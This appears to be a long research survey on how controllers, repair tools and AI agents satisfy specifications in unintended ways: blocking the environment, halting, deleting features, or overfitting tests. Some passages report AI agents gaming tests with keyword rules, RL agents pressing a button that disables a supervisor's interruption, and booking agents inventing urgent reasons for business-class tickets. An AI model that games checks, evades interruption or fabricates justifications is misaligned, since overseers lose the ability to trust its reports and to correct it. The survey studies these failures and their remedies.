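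When a specification is unrealizable, a tool can also search for a missing assumption automatically. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the system does. D'Ippolito and colleagues set a stronger condition, that the system be unable to falsify the assumptions from any state of the environment model. This rules out cases in which the environment could have met its assumptions but has reached a state where the system can prevent it from doing so. They state that no solution is anomalous under this condition, and that checking the condition does not increase the complexity of synthesis.

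Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong, and the maze shows why. Another robot can keep visiting its corners only if the system leaves the passage free, so an accurate assumption about that robot depends on the system's behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues made a version of the maze with assumptions that the robot could not falsify, but only by letting the obstacle jump over the robot and move two cells at a time. That was fine for comparing algorithms, but a designer who did the same would get a guarantee about an obstacle that doesn't exist.

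### Leaving the environment a way out

The alternative is to keep the specification and restrict the strategies that a tool may return. D'Ippolito and colleagues define two such restrictions. Under the weaker one, a best-effort controller may make the assumptions unattainable after some history only if no other correct controller could have kept them attainable after the same history. Such a controller can still block the environment by choosing to enter a situation in which every correct controller has to block it. Under the stronger one, an assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions if the environment could otherwise have done so within the safety rules.

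Ehlers and colleagues require controllers to be cooperative, meaning that at every point in a run, at least one continuation satisfies all the assumptions. Since the controller is correct, that continuation also satisfies the guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues have almost the same requirement for liveness assumptions, which they call non-conflictingness.

Neither requirement can be added to the specification as another formula about runs. Suppose two robots wait beside the door, and it never opens. If it had opened, the first robot would have crossed, while the second would have stepped into the doorway and stayed there. Both robots produce the same run, but only the first always leaves it possible for the door to open infinitely often. A temporal-logic formula can't distinguish them because it is evaluated on one run at a time, and they differ in what would have happened on other runs.

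The synthesis algorithm therefore has to change, so Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth fixed point inside the other three. It keeps a waiting position only if some sequence of moves by the two players leads from it to progress. The position in the doorway still counts as winning because the robot can step aside, but the ranking now makes the robot do so. The added fixed point does not raise the standard bound on the running time. With n positions and d nested fixed points, the bound is proportional to n^⌈d/2⌉, which is n² for both three and four fixed points.

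In practice, the new algorithm was about ten times slower on the mazes and produced much larger strategies:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm (always blocked) | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | under 1 s, 10 states | under 1 s, 46 states |
| 3 × 10 | under 1 s, 34 states | 8 s, 1,401 states |
| 3 × 20 | 21 s, 64 states | 201 s, 5,799 states |
| 25 × 2 | under 1 s, 94 states | 4 s, 2,144 states |
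| 63 × 2 | under 1 s, 397 states | 32 s, 14,259 states |

Much of the difference in size arises because a blocking robot has very little to do. In the version where blocking was impossible, the standard algorithm needed 3,926 states and took 37 seconds for the 3 × 20 maze, while the new one needed 6,000 states and took 163 seconds.

Ehlers and colleagues similarly delete moves that leave the environment without a legal reply, and they require a path from every winning position to each condition the environment must meet infinitely often. On the small grid, the total time rose from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds. On a 32 × 32 maze with a door, it rose from about 28 to 464 seconds, and memory use almost tripled. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024), Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert also synthesize systems that avoid blocking the environment even where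 the specification allows it, and they add faster ways to detect specifications that allow blocking.

A cooperative controller must leave the environment some way to meet the assumptions made about it, but it can still block the environment most of the time. For example, a robot could stand in the doorway for a thousand steps, move aside for one, and return unless the door opened at exactly the right moment. This satisfies the definition because the door will always have another opportunity to open. The published algorithms favour moves that shorten the path to a goal, so they would probably not produce this strategy, but the definition allows it.

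Majumdar and colleagues describe a more realistic version of the problem. Their method assumes that the environment is "maximally flexible", meaning that it can use any opening the system leaves. If the obstacle has to return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery before it can go to the upper right, the robot may block the way back while leaving the way forward open. The model doesn't include the battery, so the algorithm doesn't detect the problem.

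Sometimes no cooperative strategy exists, for instance when the environment can move into a position where it has no legal moves. Ehlers and colleagues suggest using a standard strategy until the play reaches a position from which cooperation is possible. Until then, nothing prevents the system from blocking its environment.

### When the environment breaks an assumption itself

These remedies all deal with a system that causes the violation. The implication also releases a system from its guarantees when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If one too many arrives, a synthesized system may stop serving any of them. A sensible system would respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away.

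Bloem and colleagues list four goals for a synthesized system. It should be correct, cooperate with its environment, meet its guarantees as well as possible when assumptions fail, and keep trying when success is possible but not certain. They compared eleven approaches and found that none met all four.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) considers strategies that leave the environment able to meet its assumptions and also fulfil as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Naively combining existing methods to achieve both goals takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, which gives up the main advantage of GR(1). The paper instead proposes synthesizing a strategy in advance and adapting it while the system runs.

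### Auditing the finished strategy

A designer can also inspect the strategy after synthesis. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) built this step into a program that synthesizes supervisors for robots, described in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. A supervisor chooses which capability to use next, such as motion planning or perception, and reacts when the capability reports success or failure. The researchers tried several ways of specifying retries in domains that included a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle and a quadcopter.

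Some realizable specifications produced supervisors that entered cycles from which they could never reach the goal. This happened with a formulation that assumes fair outcomes for retries and uses extra memory to record which capabilities still have to succeed. The researchers recommend a formulation that states the system's goal directly and omits this memory. Within their computing budget, it was the only one that produced executable supervisors in all six comparisons.

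The auditor explores every state that the strategy can reach and looks for deadlocks and for states with no path to the goal. If it confirms such a defect, the program does not turn the strategy into an executable controller. The program also tests for well-separation but uses the result only for diagnosis, because a specification can allow blocking even if the synthesized strategy does not block.

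An audit covers only the strategy that the tool returned, so it must be repeated whenever the specification changes. It also accepts a supervisor that has a path to the goal but may never follow it. Conner and colleagues note that their checks do not establish non-conflictingness.

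## Controllers that stay safe by doing nothing

A robot that parks in a doorway avoids having to make deliveries by making an assumption about its environment false. If its specification only listed situations to avoid and didn't require deliveries, the robot could satisfy it by standing still in any safe spot, whatever the assumptions about the environment.

### Why halting is enough

Suppose the specification is G safe, where *safe* is true in every acceptable state. Suppose the controller canreach a safe state without passing through an unsafe one, and can then stay there whatever the environment does. A controller that goes there and stops satisfies the specification on every run. This remains true however many hazards the designer excludes, as long as one such state is left. The argument fails for an aeroplane in flight, which has nowhere to stop, and for a car if the specification counts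 standing in a traffic lane as unsafe.

Adding F goal ("eventually reach the goal") rules out this controller unless it rests in a goal state, but it still allows slow controllers. If the controller and its surroundings have finitely many joint states, and the controller must succeed against every environment, the number of joint states limits the delay, because a run that returned to the same joint state before reaching the goal could repeat that loop forever. The limit can still be millions of steps, so a designer who cares about time needs to add a deadline. One visit satisfies F goal, so a controller that should keep returning to the goal needs GF goal.

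These additions can also make the specification unrealizable. The designer then has to add environment assumptions, which the controller might falsify.

A synthesis algorithm that favours small solutions is more likely to produce a controller that halts. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) warns that a run consisting only of the initial state can satisfy a specification without a liveness formula, and that the synthesis algorithm looks for the simplest possible system. In systems that mix discrete switching with continuous motion, a controller might even block every run, so that any requirement on all runs holds trivially. *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (2011) therefore defines a controller's strategy so that at least one run is always consistent with it.

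### Supervisors that block

Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded and survey in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, has a standard condition against getting stuck. The theory models a plant as an automaton that changes state when events occur. A supervisor can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. The designer marks the states that represent completed work.

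A supervisor must satisfy controllability and nonblocking, which *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) relates to safety and liveness, respectively. Controllability means that no uncontrollable event can take the plant outside the permitted behaviour. Nonblocking means that the supervised plant can still reach a marked state from every state it can reach.

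Suppose two machines share a drill and a clamp. Each needs both tools to finish a part and returns neither until then. The only rule is that the machines never hold the same tool at once. If machine A takes the drill and machine B takes the clamp, both wait forever without breaking the rule. A nonblocking supervisor stops B from taking the clamp while A holds the drill, and stops A from taking the drill while B holds the clamp.

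*Identification of Minimally Restrictive Assembly Sequences using Supervisory Control Theory* (2025) describes an automaton of permitted assembly sequences with 33 states and 45 transitions. One state was a dead end, where the product was unfinished but no further step satisfied the constraints. Nonblocking synthesis removed it and produced a supervisor with 25 states and 34 transitions, though part of the reduction came from merging equivalent states. The dead end was in the model of the constraints, so no finished controller ever got stuck there.

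Unlike most reactive synthesis tools, supervisor synthesis looks for the least restrictive solution. Such a solution exists because the union of permitted behaviours that satisfy controllability also satisfies it. The behaviour with no runs always qualifies, as *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) notes for a variant of the theory in which supervisors can also force events. The least restrictive supervisor may therefore be empty.

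Synthesis tools treat an empty supervisor as an error. In one tool, documented in Eclipse's *Resulting supervisor*, the algorithm reports the error and writes no output file if no initial state remains. A supervisor that permits almost nothing is harder to notice because the tool returns it normally. Eclipse's *Resolving issues with too limited behavior* attributes such supervisors to requirements that are too strict or that conflict, and to parts missing from the plant model. It adds that engineers often find these problems only during validation.

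Nonblocking also guarantees less than F goal. It ensures that the plant can always reach a marked state, but the plant may loop forever without doing so. The audit by Conner and colleagues has the same limit. If the plant has no uncontrollable events and the designer marks the idle initial state as complete, a supervisor that disables every event is nonblocking, though least restrictive synthesis would not choose it.

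### High scores from avoided conditions

Signal temporal logic applies temporal operators to real-valued signals such as position and speed. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) describes its robustness score as a measure of how far a signal satisfies a formula. In *Ro-To-Go!* (2025), Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues call this score a common objective for optimal robot control.

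A basic condition such as a ≥ 0 is scored by the value of a. "Not" flips the sign of a score, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time. If the whole formula's score is positive, the formula holds.

Take the rule "whenever the obstacle is nearer than 10 m, drive slowly". Let d be the distance in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and let "slowly" mean at most 5 m/s. Then *near* scores 10 − d and *slow* scores 5 − v. The rule means "not near, or slow", so its score at any moment is

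max(−near, slow) = max(d − 10, 5 − v).

The score for a whole run is the lowest value along the way:

| Run | Score at the lowest point |
|---|---|
| Slows to 3 m/s in good time and passes at 8 m | max(−2, 2) = 2 |
| Passes at 12 m, driving at 20 m/s | max(2, −15) = 2 |
| Parks 50 m away | max(40, 5) = 40 |

The score doesn't reward driving past the obstacle carefully, whether distance is measured in metres or kilometres. In metres, the score at 50 m is at least 40 at any speed. Slow driving earns at most 5, and only at a standstill, so a higher score requires staying more than 15 m away. In kilometres, 50 m contributes only 0.04, and the easiest way to get a high score is to stop the car.

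Parking scores poorly if the car must also come within 1 m of a destination 100 m away in the next minute. The score for this requirement is 1 minus the car's smallest distance from the destination in metres, so it is at most 1. Since "and" takes the minimum of the requirements' scores, the combined score can't exceed 1 either. The parked car gets −99, while a car that passes the obstacle carefully and reaches the destination exactly gets 1.

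A designer can also require a fixed margin instead of maximizing the score. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) splits a formula into the sets of basic conditions that are each enough to satisfy the formula with a given margin. At any one moment, the rule above has two such sets, one for keeping far away and one for driving slowly. Requiring a fixed margin removes the reward for extra distance, but a car that never goes near the obstacle still meets the requirement.

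This example is only a calculation, but trained agents have avoided the condition of a rule in ordinary temporal logic, which doesn't use scores. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained agents in FrozenLake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and added the rule G(act → F reset), which requires an agent that enters the square *act* to visit *reset* later. One eight-move route visits both squares, and another of the same length avoids *act*.

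When the reward depended only on satisfying the formula, agents tended to avoid *act*. In 44 of 50 training runs, the reset rule was idle more often than in comparable policies, by an average of 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward that also tracked progress towards satisfying the formula had the opposite effect. Bacchiani recommends retraining towards policies that exercise the rule and adding scenarios that force its condition to occur. In a separate experiment with a formula that required a visit to *act*, agents learned to go there in all 50 runs.

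In Taxi, another standard test environment, the agents had to pick up and drop off a passenger, and to visit a maintenance location if they entered a maintenance-warning situation. Under all three reward schemes, every agent transported the passenger and avoided the warning, so the maintenance rule held only vacuously, because its condition was never met. An owner might want a taxi to behave this way, so this is weak evidence of an unwanted solution.

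### Filters that stop short of the goal

A control barrier function is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive exactly in the safe set. A safety filter takes the command of an ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible so that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. In this common version of the condition, h can shrink by at most a fixed proportion per unit of time. It never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

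Suppose a robot's controller always sends it straight towards a goal, at a speed proportional to the distance. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 m has its centre 4 m from the goal, and the robot starts directly behind it, 8 m from the goal. Let h be the squared distance to the obstacle's centre, minus 1. At the obstacle's edge, 5 m from the goal, h is zero and the filter prevents it from decreasing further. The controller commands 5 m/s forwards there, but the closest permitted command is zero. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches the edge and settles there, satisfying the safety constraint without ever reaching the goal.

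This resting point is unstable because a small sideways push gives the robot's velocity a component along the edge, which carries it around. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain that, for topological reasons, one unstable resting point is the best one can expect when the safe set has a hole. In worse cases the filter creates several, and some attract the system from nearby states. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) reports two unwanted resting points, found numerically at (3, 3) and (3.161, 2.123), for a point that could move freely in a convex, bounded safe set with no obstacle to go around.

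In obstacle-avoidance simulations by Chen and colleagues, filtered controllers met the barrier condition but still had unwanted resting points that attracted the system. To address this, the researchers tuned the original controller, the constant α and the filter's weights together. They penalized simulated runs that stayed far from the goal, and required the original controller to remain stable without the filter after every update. The tuned controllers could remove the attracting points and stay in the safe set, but the method covers only linear systems with linear controllers.

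Several robots can also block one another. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, consider robots whose corridors cross in a conflict region that at most one robot's centre may occupy at a time. A state in which every robot has zero speed and zero acceleration and none has cleared the region is safe, but they define it as deadlock. Their controller adds a cost with a matrix that sets how strongly each robot yields to each of the others. If the entry q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the cost pushes robot 1 to accelerate less than robot 2, which breaks the tie. The paper derives conditions on the matrix and the original controllers that rule out deadlock.

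Other methods intervene only after a deadlock occurs. *FORMULA* (2026) deals with robot formations in narrow passages, where conservative barrier constraints can block feasible forward motion. It detects robots that barely move while safety penalties dominate, and shifts the reference positions they follow until the conflict eases. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes an earlier method that nudges each robot to its right, and another that rotates robots around each other but has a theoretical guarantee for at most three robots.

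### Agents that learned to hold still

Learned controllers can also learn to do nothing when the task is part of their objective. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a target orientation. The reward measured how close the pen was to the target, and a separate constraint limited how often the hand could drop it. With a limit of 0.01 expected drops per attempt, the hand learned nothing about the task and didn't move. The researchers raised the limit to 0.1. They also gave their agents a learned prediction of how many steps remained before a failure, which improved performance and reduced failures across their tests.

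A motionless hand satisfied the constraint but scored poorly on the reward. The researchers blame early penalties that discouraged exploration, so this was partly a failure of the search. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross an island without entering the water and could not choose to stay still. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the attempt timed out after 100 steps. Giving the agent its distance to the nearest water fixed the problem. This experiment does not count as a formal specification satisfied in an unintended way, because the agent had only a reward.

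Language-model agents can also satisfy company rules by stopping early. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books business trips. It must check the distance before any booking, and may not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops satisfies both rules. In the paper's experiments, unguarded agents often booked nothing.

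The repair also requires that a booking eventually succeed. Until it does, the guard refuses the agent's "done" command and suggests a permitted next step, because an agent told only that a call was forbidden may keep repeating it. On 47 tasks in one test domain, an agent based on the model Gemma 4 complied in all five attempts on 51% of tasks without a guard. The figure was 28% with DynaGuard, in which another language model judges each call, and 72% with MENTOR.

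### When stopping is the right response

People disagree about inaction partly because the harm it does varies so much. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that a formal reading of traffic law has to be useful as well as valid. In its example of a valid but useless reading, a car may change lanes only if no other driver would have to adjust. Such overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) restates the point as a rule that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap, so a car can fail by waiting even if it never hits anything.

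Designers of other systems want them to stop when something goes wrong. Bacchiani tested agents in a grid world where a supervisor may interrupt the agent before it reaches its goal, and where pressing a button disables the interruption. Agents trained only on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents trained on a formula that forbade pressing it left it alone in all 50. They reached the goal half the time, which was the most that the interruptions allowed, and stopping was correct the rest of the time.

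Pressure to finish also has risks. The travel agents that Anand and colleagues studied often invented an urgent reason so they could book business class. If no permitted ticket exists, an agent that must eventually book something has no honest way to comply. MENTOR therefore accepts "done" after a preset number of calls, even without a booking.

One specification can accommodate both views if it states when stopping is acceptable. A delivery robot's specification could be G safe ∧ (F delivered ∨ F fault), which excuses the robot from delivering if a fault occurs. As with any assumption, the exception works only if the robot can't trigger the fault signal itself.

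## Programs that satisfy an incomplete specification

A controller can often satisfy its specification by standing still, and a program that has to return a result can do the same by returning an empty one. For example, suppose the specification for a function that sorts numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

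Extra requirements rule out the empty list but still allow other wrong answers. For the input [2, 1, 1], the correct output is [1, 1, 2], and every version of the specification below except the last also allows a wrong one:

| Requirements on the output | A wrong output they allow |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | the empty list |
| The above, and the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| The above, and every output value occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
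| The above, and every input value occurs in the output | [1, 2, 2] |
| The above, and every value occurs as often as in the input | none |

The last version requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Together with ascending order, this leaves exactly one possible output for any list of numbers. The fourth version uses the same "if and only if" that fixed Lahiri's example about the elements common to two arrays, but that condition isn't enough for sorting, which must preserve duplicates.

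People easily forget to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, because the word "sort" describes only what should change. Standard sorting methods move elements around, so a human-written program will usually preserve the elements even if nobody asked for that. The requirement is also harder to write down than ascending order, which involves comparing only neighbouring elements. Specifying a rearrangement involves counting how often each value occurs or pairing up the positions in the two lists.

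*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a tool that repairs programs automatically, on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg satisfied this check by changing the program so that it always returned an empty list.

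### Editing a program until it passes its tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how GenProg tries to repair a faulty program using a set of tests, at least one of which fails. GenProg concentrates on code that runs during the failing tests, and creates random patches that delete statements there or copy in code from elsewhere in the program. It scores each patch by the tests that the patched program passes, then selects patches, favoring high scores, and recombines and mutates them. It stops when a patched program passes every test or time runs out.

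A test suite is a finite specification. If test i pairs an input xᵢ with an expected output yᵢ, a suite of n tests amounts to

f(x₁) = y₁ ∧ f(x₂) = y₂ ∧ … ∧ f(xₙ) = yₙ.

A test suite with n inputs is a contract whose precondition covers only those inputs. A function that looks up the n expected answers in a table and returns nonsense for every other input satisfies it. Researchers call a patch plausible if the patched program passes every test, but a plausible patch can still be wrong because passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the program behaves as intended.

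### Patches that delete the failing feature

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that the tool had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs such as the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reran the 414 patches behind this result.

GenProg produced 304 patches that gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed. The errors went undetected because of flaws in how the tests were checked. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, and ignored its output. If we treat those scripts as the specification, it was a very weak one. PHP's test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could affect its own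 test result. The software around the script also read only part of the exit code and counted some crashes as passes.

The other 110 patches were plausible and covered 18 defects. Only five of them, for two defects, were correct. Qi and colleagues wrote a new test that exposed the fault in each plausible patch they judged wrong.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting a single statement or block, or inserting an early return or exit. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass. Some patches for libtiff removed a faulty check for integer overflow. This brought back an earlier version's security hole, which let a remote attacker run code.

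Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces an "if" to always take the same branch, or inserts an early return. They compared it with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order:

| Tool | Defects attempted | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
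|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

The more elaborate tools did no better than Kali, which only deletes code. Deletion is occasionally the right repair, since three of Kali's patches were correct.

These cases arose spontaneously, and Qi and colleagues checked every reported patch, so their results also show how often plausible patches were wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 (95%) were wrong. This rate applies to one tool with a limited set of edits, and to a benchmark of 105 "defects", 36 of which were deliberate changes to what the program did.

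Stronger tests ruled out GenProg's wrong patches but didn't lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test software, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) suggests an explanation. For the defects where GenProg, RSRepair and AE had found only wrong patches, the correct patches found by two newer tools were outside the three older tools' search spaces. Larger search spaces also contain many more wrong patches that pass the tests.

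Qi and colleagues conclude that a test suite can be good enough for human developers and still be too weak for an automatic tool. A developer who sees a failing test for a feature knows the feature is supposed to exist.

### Tests that the repair tool never saw

Smith and colleagues measured the problem by giving a repair tool one set of tests and judging its patches with another. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), they also coined "overfitting patch", after the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data but does not generalize.

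Researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. One task was to find the median of three numbers. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment description, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a model solution.

When GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) worked from the instructor's tests, each tool's median patch passed all the tests the tool was given but only 75% of the held-out ones. If a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break something than to fix it. Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests, and worse when they worked from the generated suite.

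The students also overfitted, although the course's grading system showed them only how many tests they had passed. The tools did no worse than the students. Overfitting therefore doesn't depend on automatic search, though the comparison is with people who were still learning to program.

### Copies that damage the original

Unlike a finite list of tests, a specification in logic can cover every input, but its writer can still leave out a requirement.

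SuSLik synthesizes programs from specifications in separation logic, which describe the contents of a computer's memory before and after a program runs. *Concise Read-Only Specifications for Better Synthesis of Programs with Pointers* (2020) describes a program that SuSLik synthesized to copy a linked list, in which each cell stores a value and a pointer to the next cell. The program produced a copy with the right values in the right order, but it also swapped the tails of the two lists, so that the first cell of the original pointed to the tail of the copy and the first cell of the copy pointed to the tail of the original.

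This satisfies the specification because both lists have the right contents. But if another part of the program held a pointer to the second cell of the original, that pointer would now lead into the copy, and changes to the copy could affect that part of the program. The paper attributes the problem to an overly permissive specification, which did not forbid changes to the original. It proposes letting the user mark parts of memory as read-only.

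*Higher-Order Specifications for Deductive Synthesis of Programs with Pointers* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the specification did not record which values the original list contained. For each cell of the original, the synthesized program allocated a new cell, then copied whatever value was already in the new cell into the original. The two lists matched, but the original data were lost. As before, the remedy was to declare the original's values constant.

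Both programs are documented cases, but the papers present them to motivate a remedy and don't report how often such cases occur. As in sorting, the missing requirement is that something should not change.

Superoptimizers, which search for the fastest code equivalent to a given piece of machine code, similarly need a list of the registers and memory locations that the rest of the program will read afterwards, because the new code may leave any value in the others. If the list omits one of these registers, the search can produce code that is faster because it never computes that register's value. This follows from how such tools define equivalence and is not a documented case.

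### Patches by language models

GenProg could only delete and copy existing code. Today, agents based on language models write new code across several files and complete many tasks that the older tools could not. Researchers often test them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue's description and the project's code. Its patch counts as a success if it passes tests the agent has not seen, including tests from the developers' own fix.

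The agents don't see these tests, so they can't search for a patch that exploits them, as GenProg could. A wrong patch that passes is usually an ordinary mistake that the tests miss. It still shows that the specification is incomplete, but is weaker evidence of what a search aimed at the specification would find.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check in which 12.75% of 251 patches by a GPT-4-based agent passed the tests but were wrong. Later studies applied stronger checks to patches that had passed. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review several, including PatchDiff, an audit that ran all the tests the projects' developers had written. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated new tests, partly by having a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests and then writing tests to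 reject them. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for tests that a patch failed but the developers' fix passed.

| Study | Patches that had passed | Failed the stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff, as reviewed by Wu and colleagues | 877, from three systems | 68 (7.8%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from the 30 top-ranked agents | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 425, from Claude Opus 4.8 | 134 (about 32%) |

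Ma and colleagues state their result as 26.8%, but that is the drop in percentage points, from 85.0% to 58.2% of all 500 tasks. The drop is about 32% of the patches that had passed. The three rates don't show that patches are getting worse, because the checks also became stricter. Wu and colleagues warn against combining figures from such different samples and procedures.

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked developers to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail if the password is a number. This case is easy to miss, and some users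 might see it as a minor lack of robustness, not a failure to do the task.

### When the stronger check is wrong

Most of these stronger checks treat the developers' fix as the standard, so they can reject a good patch that legitimately behaves differently. Before their main experiment, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests that depended on details of the developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests.

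PatchDiff ran the developers' tests and also searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. It found such inputs for 260 of the 877 patches. These differences can be hard to judge. People examined 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

Wu and colleagues also describe a study in which five professional developers assessed each of 189 patches, mostly from older tools. All five agreed on only 118. Informed people can therefore disagree about whether a patch fulfills its purpose, even when they can read all the code.

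OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests require details missing from the task description. Others check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named insufficient checking as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision.

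### When agents can see the tests

Some experiments are closer to GenProg's situation because the agent or the system around it uses tests to choose a patch. In one that Wu and colleagues review, language models wrote their own tests from each issue's description. Of the patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After the models revised their patches using the visible tests, more patches passed those tests, but the shares that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%.

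*AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. An agent edited by DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the cases visible during development but 28.3 on held-out cases. On another benchmark, two DeepSeek models made their agents look for keywords in each task and follow a fixed plan for each category found in the visible cases. This raised their scores on visible cases by 8.1 and 59.4 points but lowered both held-out scores by about 15 points.

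The keyword rules are good evidence of overfitting because anyone can read them in the code. A lower score on hidden cases than on visible ones is weaker evidence because, as *OWE-Bench* (2026) points out, the hidden cases may be harder or deliberately different. In one of its tasks, designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores dropped more on hidden cases than those of the best-known designs did, but building size accounted for about half of the extra drop.

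### Requirements that nobody stated

A patch that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted, but even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. The agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

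Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, looked for requirements that the original developers had also missed. They collected 212 changes to open-source projects that had passed tests and review but introduced a defect that people later fixed. One change altered how the testing tool pytest recognizes a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of Python and its packages. The new method checked for a standard marker file. Environments created by the package manager conda lacked this file, so pytest began to run tests from installed packages.

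The researchers gave 11 models the original tasks without mentioning the later defects. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. About three quarters of the patches that did the stated task failed tests for the later defect. Human developers had made the same mistake in every task, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents' patches contain defects in general. When the researchers described the defect to the models, the average success rate was 91.2%, so the models could usually meet the requirement when it was stated.

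## Verified code with specifications written by language models

Programmers can use a verification language to prove that code meets its specification, instead of relying on tests. Dafny is one such language, Verus verifies Rust programs, and people use Lean for both programs and mathematics.

This Dafny function halves an even number:

```
method Half(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  requires n % 2 == 0
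  ensures r + r == n
{ r := n / 2; }
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the function to even n. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and the last line is the code, in which `/` rounds down. Dafny passes the claim to an automatic solver, which can prove such simple arithmetic without a written proof. Without the precondition the proof would fail, because for n = 3 the code returns 1, and 1 + 1 is not 3. For longer programs, the author has to add hints, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop.

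In Lean, the author states the specification as a theorem and supplies the proof:

```
def half (n : Nat) : Nat := n / 2

theorem half_spec (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) : half n + half n = n := by
  unfold half
  omega
```

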